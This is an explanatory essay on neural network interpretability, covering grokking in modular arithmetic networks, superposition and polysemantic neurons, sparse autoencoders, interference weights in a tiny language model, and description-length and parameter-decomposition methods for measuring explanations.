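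Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found gaps in both accounts. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU units multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' description was compatible with many settings of the weights, including some that would perform badly. Stander and colleagues had tested their description by changing the networks, for instance by swapping the tables for the two inputs, which reduced accuracy to 1%. But when Wu and colleagues made the same changes to a network that could not work as described, the results went in the same direction.

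In Wu and colleagues' account, the matrices permute a small set of vectors, just as rotating a tetrahedron moves its corners onto one another. The network has at least one hidden unit for each pair of vectors. This explains why networks trained on five cards learn one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another family of the same size. The common family needs five vectors and so at least 25 units, while the rare one needs ten vectors and at least 100 units. Gradient descent therefore favored the family that needed fewer units, although a mathematician would more naturally compare the sizes of the matrices, which are the same here.

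Even this account covers only about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues used each explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them. Later work has not fully settled which explanation is right. McCracken and colleagues favor the coset explanation and conjecture that a looser version of it covers all groups. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) develops a theory based on irreducible representations.

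An explanation can therefore fit a network's outputs and survive several experiments without being faithful, that is, without matching the network's internal computation. This problem also arises with the clock and pizza algorithms. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock's waves explain 81% of the variation in scores generated by the pizza formula, and the reverse is also true. Researchers can tell the two algorithms apart only if they have thought of both and test a property that differs between them, such as whether the score of the right answer depends on the distance between a and b.

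### The solution with the smaller weights

Nanda and colleagues' network soon memorized the answers to all the training sums, but it did badly on other sums until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. The wave method had started to form after about 1,400 passes, while the memorized answers were still in place, but accuracy didn't jump until training removed those answers.

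What removed them was probably weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalizes large weights:

total loss = error on the training examples + (α/2) · (sum of all squared weights).

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a solution efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Networks learn to memorize quickly, but each new example they memorize requires more weight. The general method takes longer to learn but needs the same weight however many examples there are. Suppose the general method needs squared weights totalling 1,000 for a given level of confidence, and memorizing needs 0.5 per example. The general method is then more efficient only above 2,000 examples. Once both are available, gradient descent can reduce the total loss by strengthening the more efficient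 one and weakening the other.

The theory predicts that a network that has already learned the general method will go back to memorizing if it continues training on too few examples, even without new data. Varma and colleagues found that accuracy on sums outside the training set did drop sharply to near zero once the training set was smaller than a critical size. As predicted, this size was the same for different strengths of weight decay. They also trained 200 networks on training sets near this size, and at least six ended with the two solutions in balance and middling accuracy.

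The sum of squared weights is a measure of simplicity that no human reader would use. It can be lower for the less readable of two arrangements. If four units already carry the same signal, taking all of it from one unit with a weight of 1 gives a sum of 1. Taking a quarter from each gives 4 × (¼)² = ¼, but a reader then has four connections to follow.

The theory doesn't cover every case of grokking. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking also happens without weight decay, and suggested that gradient descent has other biases with a similar effect. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained without weight decay learned modular addition and subtraction while their weights kept growing. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the size of each update relative to the weights, which is larger when the weights are small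 or the learning rate is high. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking with penalties other than the sum of the squared weights.

With weight decay, though, the connection is strong. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) varied the learning rate by a factor of ten. The time until grokking changed sevenfold, but the overall size of the weights at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. Changing the weight decay changed this value. So weight size is a good implicit simplicity measure for a given training setup, but not for gradient descent in general. Weight size also can't be the only reason networks learn waves, because *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found a similar handful of frequencies in networks trained without weight decay.

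### From toy tasks to language models

Some of these findings also hold in other systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and has to draw their sum. The generator computes the same products of sines and cosines as the clock algorithm.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studies how Llama, a language model from Meta, answers questions such as what time it is four hours after 18:00. The toy results suggest it would use a circle with 24 positions. Llama does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, because it treats the question as ordinary addition in base ten. For example, six units with period 5 together roughly indicate the remainder when the sum is divided by 5. The toy results were therefore a good guide to what to look for, but not to the overall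 method.

Grokking may carry over less well to language models. Varma and colleagues' explanation requires a clear gap between an inefficient solution that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly, with nothing in between. They expect a language model to combine many mechanisms that differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Stander and colleagues had every possible input and a complete mathematical theory of their task, which nobody has for a language model, and still found their network hard to interpret.

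It is also hard to predict which solution a new network will learn. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the irreducible representations a network uses depend on its random initial weights, and researchers find out which ones only after training.

Modular addition partly supports the mismatch thesis. Gradient descent did not find the textbook method, but a reader who knows trigonometry needs only a page of explanation to follow the method it found. To understand the networks trained on rearrangements, the reader needs a university course in algebra, and the best explanation still doesn't fit about half of them.

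Modular multiplication shows that understanding a network can depend on knowing the right mathematics. Earlier studies found that networks trained on it used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the algorithm looked messy because of how it was analyzed. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed number must be raised to produce it. With a modulus of 7 and powers of 3, the logarithm of 2 is 2 and the logarithm of 6 is 3. Adding them gives 5, and 3⁵ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, as does 2 × 6. When the numbers are ordered by their logarithms, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be adding on circles again. Number theorists had already developed discrete logarithms, but nobody has a comparable theory for most of what a language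 model does.

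## Do networks pack unrelated functions into the same parts?

The arithmetic networks each had a single task, so almost everything in them served it. A language model has to handle chemistry, French and football with the same units, and many of those units respond to things that seem unrelated. For years, much of the field believed that networks pack unrelated functions together to save space. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had established that view argued that it was largely mistaken.

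### Neurons with several triggers

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls a well-known example from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In a 2023 study at Anthropic, a rater scored the neurons of a small language model for interpretability from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, also published in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

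Polysemantic neurons are like the transistor that helps with both tuning and amplification. Someone who sees such a neuron fire can't tell what it is responding to without checking other neurons.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated superposition in toy models, which are networks small enough to study completely. They also popularized the claim that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) examines that claim. For example, the outputs of two neurons are two numbers that mark a point in a plane. An active feature moves that point in its own direction, which need not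 line up with either neuron's axis.

### Five features in two neurons

Suppose a network has to pass five yes-or-no features through a layer of two neurons and recover them on the other side. It can give them five directions, 72° apart, like the spokes of a wheel. Let w_j be the direction of feature j, with length 1, and let h be the sum of the directions of all active features. The network can then recover feature j as

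output_j = ReLU(1.447 · (w_j · h) − 0.447).

The product w_j · h measures how far the point lies in direction j. When one feature is active, this product is 1 for its own direction, 0.31 for the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.447 makes the neighbours' values negative, and the ReLU turns all negative values into zero. The network therefore recovers a single active feature perfectly, but it makes mistakes when two are active at once.

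| Active features | Recovered values for features 1 to 5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 | 2.2 |

In the last row, both active features disappear and the one between them appears instead. Whether this matters depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how rarely each one is active. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about one case in a thousand, and the expected squared error is about 0.0013. The network could instead give two features a neuron each and always guess the average for the other three, but the error would be about 23 times as large. If each feature is active a third of the time, sharing neurons is worse, with an error of 0.86 compared with 0.67 for separate neurons.

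Larger layers have much more room. A layer of 256 neurons has only 256 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in such a layer typically overlap by about 1/√256, or 0.06, compared with 0.31 for neighbours on the wheel.

Sharing neurons in this way may be one reason that solutions that are simple for an optimizer can be opaque to people. Five neurons could carry the five features without any error, but the layer would be two and a half times as wide. If width is limited, gradient descent can lower the loss by making features share neurons, even though this causes rare mistakes. In the example, if direction 1 lies along the first neuron, that neuron's output is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. A person would need to know all five directions to work out what the neuron does.

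The claim about directions doesn't hold for every feature. Lee and colleagues list several exceptions, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, much as the modular addition networks arrange numbers. They also describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Using a simple linear test, researchers could read the colour of each piece from the network's activations only 62% to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when they tested whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A representation can therefore look tangled because researchers are looking for the wrong concept.

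### Unpacking the directions

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, a second network might recover them. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations, converts them into a longer list of numbers and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Its training loss is

(reconstruction error)² + λ · (total activity in the long list),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on activity. The penalty encourages the autoencoder to describe each input with as few active entries as possible. In the wheel example, most inputs lie on one of five spokes. A list with one entry per spoke can describe each of them with a single active entry, while the two original neurons usually both have to be active. The autoencoder therefore tends to find the spokes, even though nobody told it where they were.

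A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input rather than only describing what the activations contain. It can therefore replace the layer, which lets researchers follow how features affect one another.

These methods have found many features that people can name. Lee and colleagues mention one for words beginning with "w" and another for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened the bridge feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model started bringing up the bridge. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports curve detectors that no single neuron contained, covering angles that the known neurons did not.

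Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a network's activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, so the features people could read left out much of what made the model good. A readable feature also may not reflect anything the network has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

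### A small model with 331 million connections

Even with a perfect list of features, we would still need to explain the connections between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic, 2026) studies these connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. The model reads and predicts tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 4,096. Its parts communicate by reading from and adding to a shared list of 256 numbers called the residual stream.

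The model stores one set of 256 numbers for every token it can read and another set of 256 for every token it can predict. If you multiply the first set for one token by the second set for another, number by number, and add the products, you get the direct effect of reading the first token on the score of the second. Turner and colleagues call this effect a virtual weight. The stored numbers, about 2.1 million in all, determine nearly 17 million virtual weights.

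They also replaced the layer's 1,024 neurons with a transcoder that had 4,096 features, and wrote out the effects of features, positions and attention in the same way. This gave about 331 million connections, over 100 times the number of weights in the model. The expanded version computes the same outputs if a separate correction makes up for the transcoder's errors.

There are so many more connections than weights that training can't set each connection separately. Changing the numbers for "IN" to make "E" more likely to follow it also changes the scores of every other token whose numbers overlap with those of "E". Some connections are therefore side effects. Turner and colleagues call a connection between readable parts an interference weight if it runs through the shared list and is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does.

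The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model reads in pieces. After "IN", it has to predict "E". The strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection only makes the predictions slightly worse. The direct route from the current token and its position scores " Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the neurons score "ATION" highest. "E" wins because all three routes give it a fairly high score.

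### Which connections matter?

To find interference weights, Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each connection. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove the connection. This is close to a direct answer, but it takes so much computation that they could measure it only for samples, even in a model this small. Effectiveness is cheaper and measures how much the connection changes the predictions, for better or worse. For a connection of strength w from the current token to a possible next token, it is

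½ · w² · p(1 − p),

averaged over the training text and counted as zero wherever the first token is absent. Here p is the probability that the model gives to the second token. A connection of strength 2 to a token with an even chance scores 0.5. A connection of strength 4 to a token with a chance of one in 10,000 scores only 0.0008, because the other routes have already ruled that token out. The "utions" connection is large but has little effect for this reason. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best connections from "IN".

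The strength of a connection is therefore an unreliable guide to what it does. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its strongest connections lead, as expected, to a Chinese full stop and parts of Chinese characters. Another responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its strongest connections lead to Arabic script.

A third feature responds to line breaks in computer code. The position of the line break has little net effect on it. Its strongest incoming connections come from positions in the text, but a second set of connections from positions, which runs through attention, almost exactly cancels them. Attention also provides the signal that the text is code, and negative connections from other kinds of blank space stop the feature from responding to those.

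Turner and colleagues then removed connections from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 45% of them raised the loss by only 0.00015 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Removing 70% raised it by about 0.01 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07 nats. With 99% removed, the model performed much worse and had about as many connections left as the original model had weights.

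Most connections hardly matter, but about 50 million remain even after 85% are removed. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. About 2.4% of the connections, or 8 million, would preserve 90% of the total benefit, and about 45 million would preserve 99%. Even 8 million is nearly three times the number of weights in the model. These estimates assume that the benefits add up, which Turner and colleagues doubt.

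Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for explaining the model, so they leave open the possibility that it has a short explanation. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words and 1,000 others begin them. Listing every connection from the first group to the second takes a million entries, but two membership lists and one rule could express the same pattern. Other researchers have tried decomposing the weights instead of the activations, or training networks to be sparse from the start. Turner and colleagues also say that their transcoder still has several polysemantic features and that the attention heads probably do several jobs each.

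Better units might shorten the description a lot, and the figure of 331 million, like any description length, depends on the language Turner and colleagues use to describe the model. But the "utions" connection can't come from a faulty transcoder, because it joins two tokens. The experiment therefore shows quite directly that compression creates misleading connections. It is weaker evidence for the mismatch thesis, because nobody has a readable model that predicts the same text equally well.

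### The neuron that responds to V shapes

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped make the case for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They assumed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back out. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that nothing later in the network reads out that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that he now interprets the supposed dog neurons as detecting objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, which is useful for recognizing both dogs and cars.

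The cat and car neuron has a similar explanation. To find out what a neuron detects, researchers often generate the image that activates it most. InceptionV1's training data contained many cats and dogs, and the generated images picked up whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the network. They also looked at what made the neuron's output most negative. They concluded that it detects V shapes, including flames, the spray from a fireboat and the pointed faces of foxes, and that round shapes lower its output.

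"V shape" is a better explanation than "cat faces or car fronts" because it is shorter and covers cases the old description would miss. This change of description resembles the Othello result, where asking a different question made the same activations readable.

Cammarata attributes most of the neurons that lack such a neat description to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds new triggers during training that are related to its existing ones. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone gives the example of a neuron in an image model that detected yellow rapeseed flowers, then extended to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

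Conditional description length makes the difference from superposition clearer. A reader has to learn each of a neuron's triggers from scratch if they are unrelated, but if they branch out from one another, each new trigger takes only a few extra bits to describe to someone who knows the previous one. The neuron's full description still gets longer with every branch. People may also read too much into such chains, since someone with a little imagination can connect almost any two things in four steps. The evidence is stronger when the triggers appear in that order across saved copies of the network, as Cammarata says he has observed.

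### From almost none to 99%

The original researchers found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the architecture. He kept the model size and training data the same but retrained the network with changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He then found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, and a large version might have separate neurons for specific cars.

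If this holds up, it is strong evidence that networks don't have to be opaque, because the same optimizer produced a readable layer after engineers changed the architecture for other reasons. But the tools also changed, and Cammarata had better images of the improved network than the early researchers had of the old one. According to Leiphone, the new tools also made the original InceptionV1 considerably more readable. Even so, Cammarata finds the deep layers messy when he retrains the original architecture, so architecture probably explains part of the improvement.

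He also tried to force superposition by cutting one early layer from 480 neurons to ten and retraining the network from scratch. Signals could not bypass this layer. The ten neurons stayed readable but covered broader categories. For instance, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Leiphone also reports that sparse autoencoder features responded to a wider range of things than the original neurons did. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* gives examples of the opposite, in which a sparse autoencoder split polysemantic neurons into more specific features, but it presents them as early results, not a systematic comparison.

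The experiment with ten neurons doesn't test superposition in the cases where it is most likely under the theory. In the wheel example, sharing was worthwhile only when features were rarely active. Curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph, so broad categories make sense even if superposition is real. Rare names and phrases in a language model would be a better test.

### Counting readable neurons in language models

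Cammarata's evidence for language models comes from what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

He warns that these percentages depend on the thresholds, especially on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron, for example, responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool listed seemingly unrelated functions for this neuron too, but many of these turned out to be places where the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

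A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Another model could use these descriptions to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

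A vague description is often enough to tell text that activates a neuron from random text. A stricter test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage caused by switching the neuron off, measured against the most that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions therefore capture most, but not all, of what the neurons contribute when they are strongly active. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. For instance, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado but also, rarely, to tornadoes.

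*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, adds independent support. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output, since a neuron with many triggers may still have just one effect. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of the neuron's triggers did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

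Together, these results make it unlikely that neurons in current language models are mostly arbitrary mixtures. The low scores from 2023 seem to have reflected the tools and small models of the time as well as the networks themselves. Superposition does sometimes happen, though. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is a clear case of unrelated things overlapping in a shared channel.

### How many neurons does one prediction need?

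Other researchers were divided over the essay. MIT Technology Review collected several responses, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of modular addition, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the outlook significantly. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He agreed that his findings were not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

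Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are probably compatible because they measure different things. A person can know what nearly every neuron mainly does without being able to explain how the model produces a particular answer.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. That limit is the rise in loss from Tigges and colleagues' experiment. In the four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

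| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At one line per neuron and 50 lines per page, a description of the neurons that account for one token in the largest Gemma model would take about 5,700 pages. inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues' own model needs a larger share of its neurons than the main reported figure, because the original test left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

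In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert, so the neurons there receive only a narrow range of text. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary grouping procedure made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and that model's router depends less on which token it is handling.

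These counts don't rule out a short explanation, because many of the neurons may do related things. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If a thousand neurons all contribute to "this is about the Gospels", a reader may need to know only their combined effect, just as one thermometer per room is enough in Simon's building. Whether this works depends on how weakly the groups of neurons interact, which none of these studies has measured across a whole model.

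### From readable neurons to a readable mechanism

Connections may be hard to read even if people can name the function of almost every neuron. In Turner and colleagues' model, the direct connections join tokens, which are easy to understand, but the strongest connection from "IN" was meaningless. In that model, 1,024 neurons also write to the same residual stream, a list of 256 numbers, so their effects must overlap even if each neuron has only one function.

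Someone could correctly label every hidden unit in the network that adds modulo 113 with the stretch of the circle it responds to, but the labels alone would not reveal that the units together carry out the clock or the pizza algorithm. Researchers who could see every unit in the networks that combine rearrangements still disagreed about the method.

For particular tasks, there is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated functions into the same parts. inneratom-ai credits the organization Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. Such circuits are much easier to study when the neurons are readable, because researchers don't have to train a second network and worry about what it left out.

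Predicting behavior in new situations is harder. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, LessWrong author testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers hoped interpretability would explain and help anticipate problematic behavior in unexpected situations. A description based on ordinary text may be accurate nearly all the time and still leave out a rare use, as "Colorado" leaves out the tornadoes. An unusual prompt could make that rare use important.

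Researchers can do some practical tasks without understanding the full mechanism. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors deliberately trained into a model. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of those they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

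## Can description length measure an explanation?

Researchers can label what each neuron in a network does without knowing how much of the network's performance those labels explain. To measure this, they can count the bits in an explanation, which is its description length, and then check how well a system performs if it follows only that explanation.

### A manual for a language model

In a hypothetical example from an online discussion, a language model with 100 billion weights has a loss of 2 nats per token, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5%. Someone writes a 300-kilobyte manual, about as long as a short novel, that explains how the model works. A person following the manual predicts tokens with a loss of 2.5 nats, a typical probability of about 8%. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 200 gigabytes, almost 700,000 times as much as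 the manual.

This comparison flatters the manual, because a much smaller network could also reach 2.5 nats. A fairer measure is

r = L(manual that reaches 2.5 nats) / L(smallest network that reaches 2.5 nats).

If a billion weights were enough, the smaller network would take up 2 gigabytes and r would be about 1/7,000. A ratio that small would count against the mismatch thesis, since most of what the model does would have a short explanation. A ratio well above 1 would support the thesis, since people would need more bits to express the same thing than the weights take up. If r is close to 1 and both lengths are huge, the model may just contain many unrelated facts.

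Like any description length, this ratio depends on the language and on what the reader already knows. If the language is unrestricted, a description can score well and explain nothing. For example, the training program and its random seed might fit into 300 kilobytes, and someone who already has the training data could use them to reproduce the model's full performance. But that person could read the whole program without learning how the trained model works.

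### One layer rewritten in English

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried something close to the manual on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They replaced the layer's neurons with a transcoder that had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active for each token. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of every feature. Another model, Llama 3 8B, then read each description and a passage of text, and predicted how active the feature would be at the end of the passage. Paulo and Belrose then replaced the features' real values in Pythia with these predictions.

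The transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a Pythia model trained on a quarter of the data. When every feature was predicted from its description, the loss matched that of a model trained on 10% to 15% of the data. Setting the transcoder's output to zero had about the same effect, so the 32,768 one-sentence descriptions contributed almost nothing.

The main problem was false alarms. Nearly all features are inactive on any given token, so even descriptions that correctly ruled out 99% of the inactive ones would produce over 300 false alarms per token, compared with 32 active features. The actual descriptions ruled out about 80%, producing more than 6,000 false alarms. Paulo and Belrose reduced this number by rescaling the predictions to match how often each feature is active, but this also removed many correct predictions.

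The rewritten layer was also larger than the original. It kept the transcoder's output directions, about 25 million numbers, while the original layer has fewer than 5 million weights. Both the descriptions and the model reading them were weak by current standards. The neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested in 2026 did much better, although that test replaced only a neuron's strong activations.

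### The cheapest dictionary

The list of active features that a sparse autoencoder produces can also serve as a code for sending a layer's activations to someone else. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the autoencoder that makes this cheapest. The sender transmits the dictionary once, so that the receiver can turn features back into activations. For every token, the sender then transmits which features are active and how strongly. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

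L₀ · (B + log₂ D).

One autoencoder for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, used about 65 of its 25,000 features per token. Specifying which features were active, with 7 bits for the strength of each, takes 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would need only one active feature, but specifying which one would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because it multiplies by 7 where its formula adds 7.) The comparison is slightly biased in the autoencoder's favour because it reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activations.

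The dictionary must be sent too, and at 7 bits per number its 25,000 features take about 134 million bits. Using the dictionary takes fewer total bits than direct sending only after roughly 34,000 tokens.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that had the same reconstruction error. When many features were active at once, each looked like a small fragment or a blur. When very few were active, the features looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an autoencoder between these extremes, whose features resembled pen strokes and could appear in several digits.

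Counting bits also helps decide whether a combination of features is common enough to justify its own entry. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time. An autoencoder can have one entry for each, or three entries for "only A", "only B" and "both". Optimizing only for sparsity favors three entries, because one is active instead of two when A and B occur together. If A and B are independent, two entries take 0.94 bits per example and three take 0.95. If they occur together 8% of the time, two entries still take 0.94 bits, but three take only 0.69.

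Ayonrinde and colleagues thought interpretable features required more than a short description. People must also be able to understand each feature separately and then add up the explanations. Otherwise, a reader might have to consider how features interact, and 25,000 features form over 312 million pairs. This condition rules out decoders that mix features in more complicated ways, even if they would give a shorter code.

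### Splitting up the weights

An autoencoder compresses the signals that pass through a network but not the weights that process them. Parameter decomposition applies the same principle to the weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. This fact might involve neurons in several layers, but they expect it to correspond to one component of the weights. Removing that component should make no difference on text where the fact is irrelevant.

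The method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains a set of components that add up to the original weights. It rewards using as few components as possible for each input and penalizes components that span many layers or many independent directions. One test used a network like the wheel described earlier, which passes five features through two neurons. APD found a component for each feature, with almost exactly the right direction but a magnitude about 11% too small. In a network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD also found a component for each function, though some components included part of a second function.

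APD was impractical for larger networks because every component was as big as the network itself. It also worked only if researchers guessed roughly how many components each input would need. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) solved both problems for toy models by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to the output. For a matrix of 768 × 3,072 weights, a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of the full matrix's 2.4 million.

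A helper network predicts each piece's importance for a given input, from 0 to 1. Training then weakens the pieces by random amounts and penalizes any change in the output. A piece with importance 0.3, for example, keeps between 30% and 100% of its strength. Since training also penalizes high importance, a piece should score highly only if the output depends on it.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches the pieces marked as unimportant for the combination whose removal does the most damage. Without this search, the method could create a separate component for every training text, each of which reproduced the right output without reflecting how the network works. The search prevents this because such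 components would interfere with one another when several were left switched on.

VPD found 9,972 active pieces in the model's 24 main matrices, and about 205 of them mattered for any one token. Many have a recognizable role. One responds to the word "it", and several respond to the first character of an emoticon. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* traces how the model predicts "her" in "the princess lost her crown". One pathway carries the information that a princess is female, and another responds to "lost" by making words like "her" more likely. The number of pieces seems to depend on the model rather than the researchers' settings, since it barely changed when they allowed VPD eight times as many. Transcoders, by contrast, split their features into ever narrower ones as their dictionaries get larger.

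The original model has a loss of 2.71 nats, which rises to 2.94 when only the pieces marked as important for each token are kept. The model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so this small increase equals all the improvement from the rest of training. The extra half a nat in the manual example could likewise mean losing most of what training achieved.

The decomposition is not a shorter description of the whole model. Each piece takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so all the pieces together take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million weights in the matrices. The saving comes from needing only 2% of the pieces at a time, but that is still 205 pieces, far more than a person can hold in mind.

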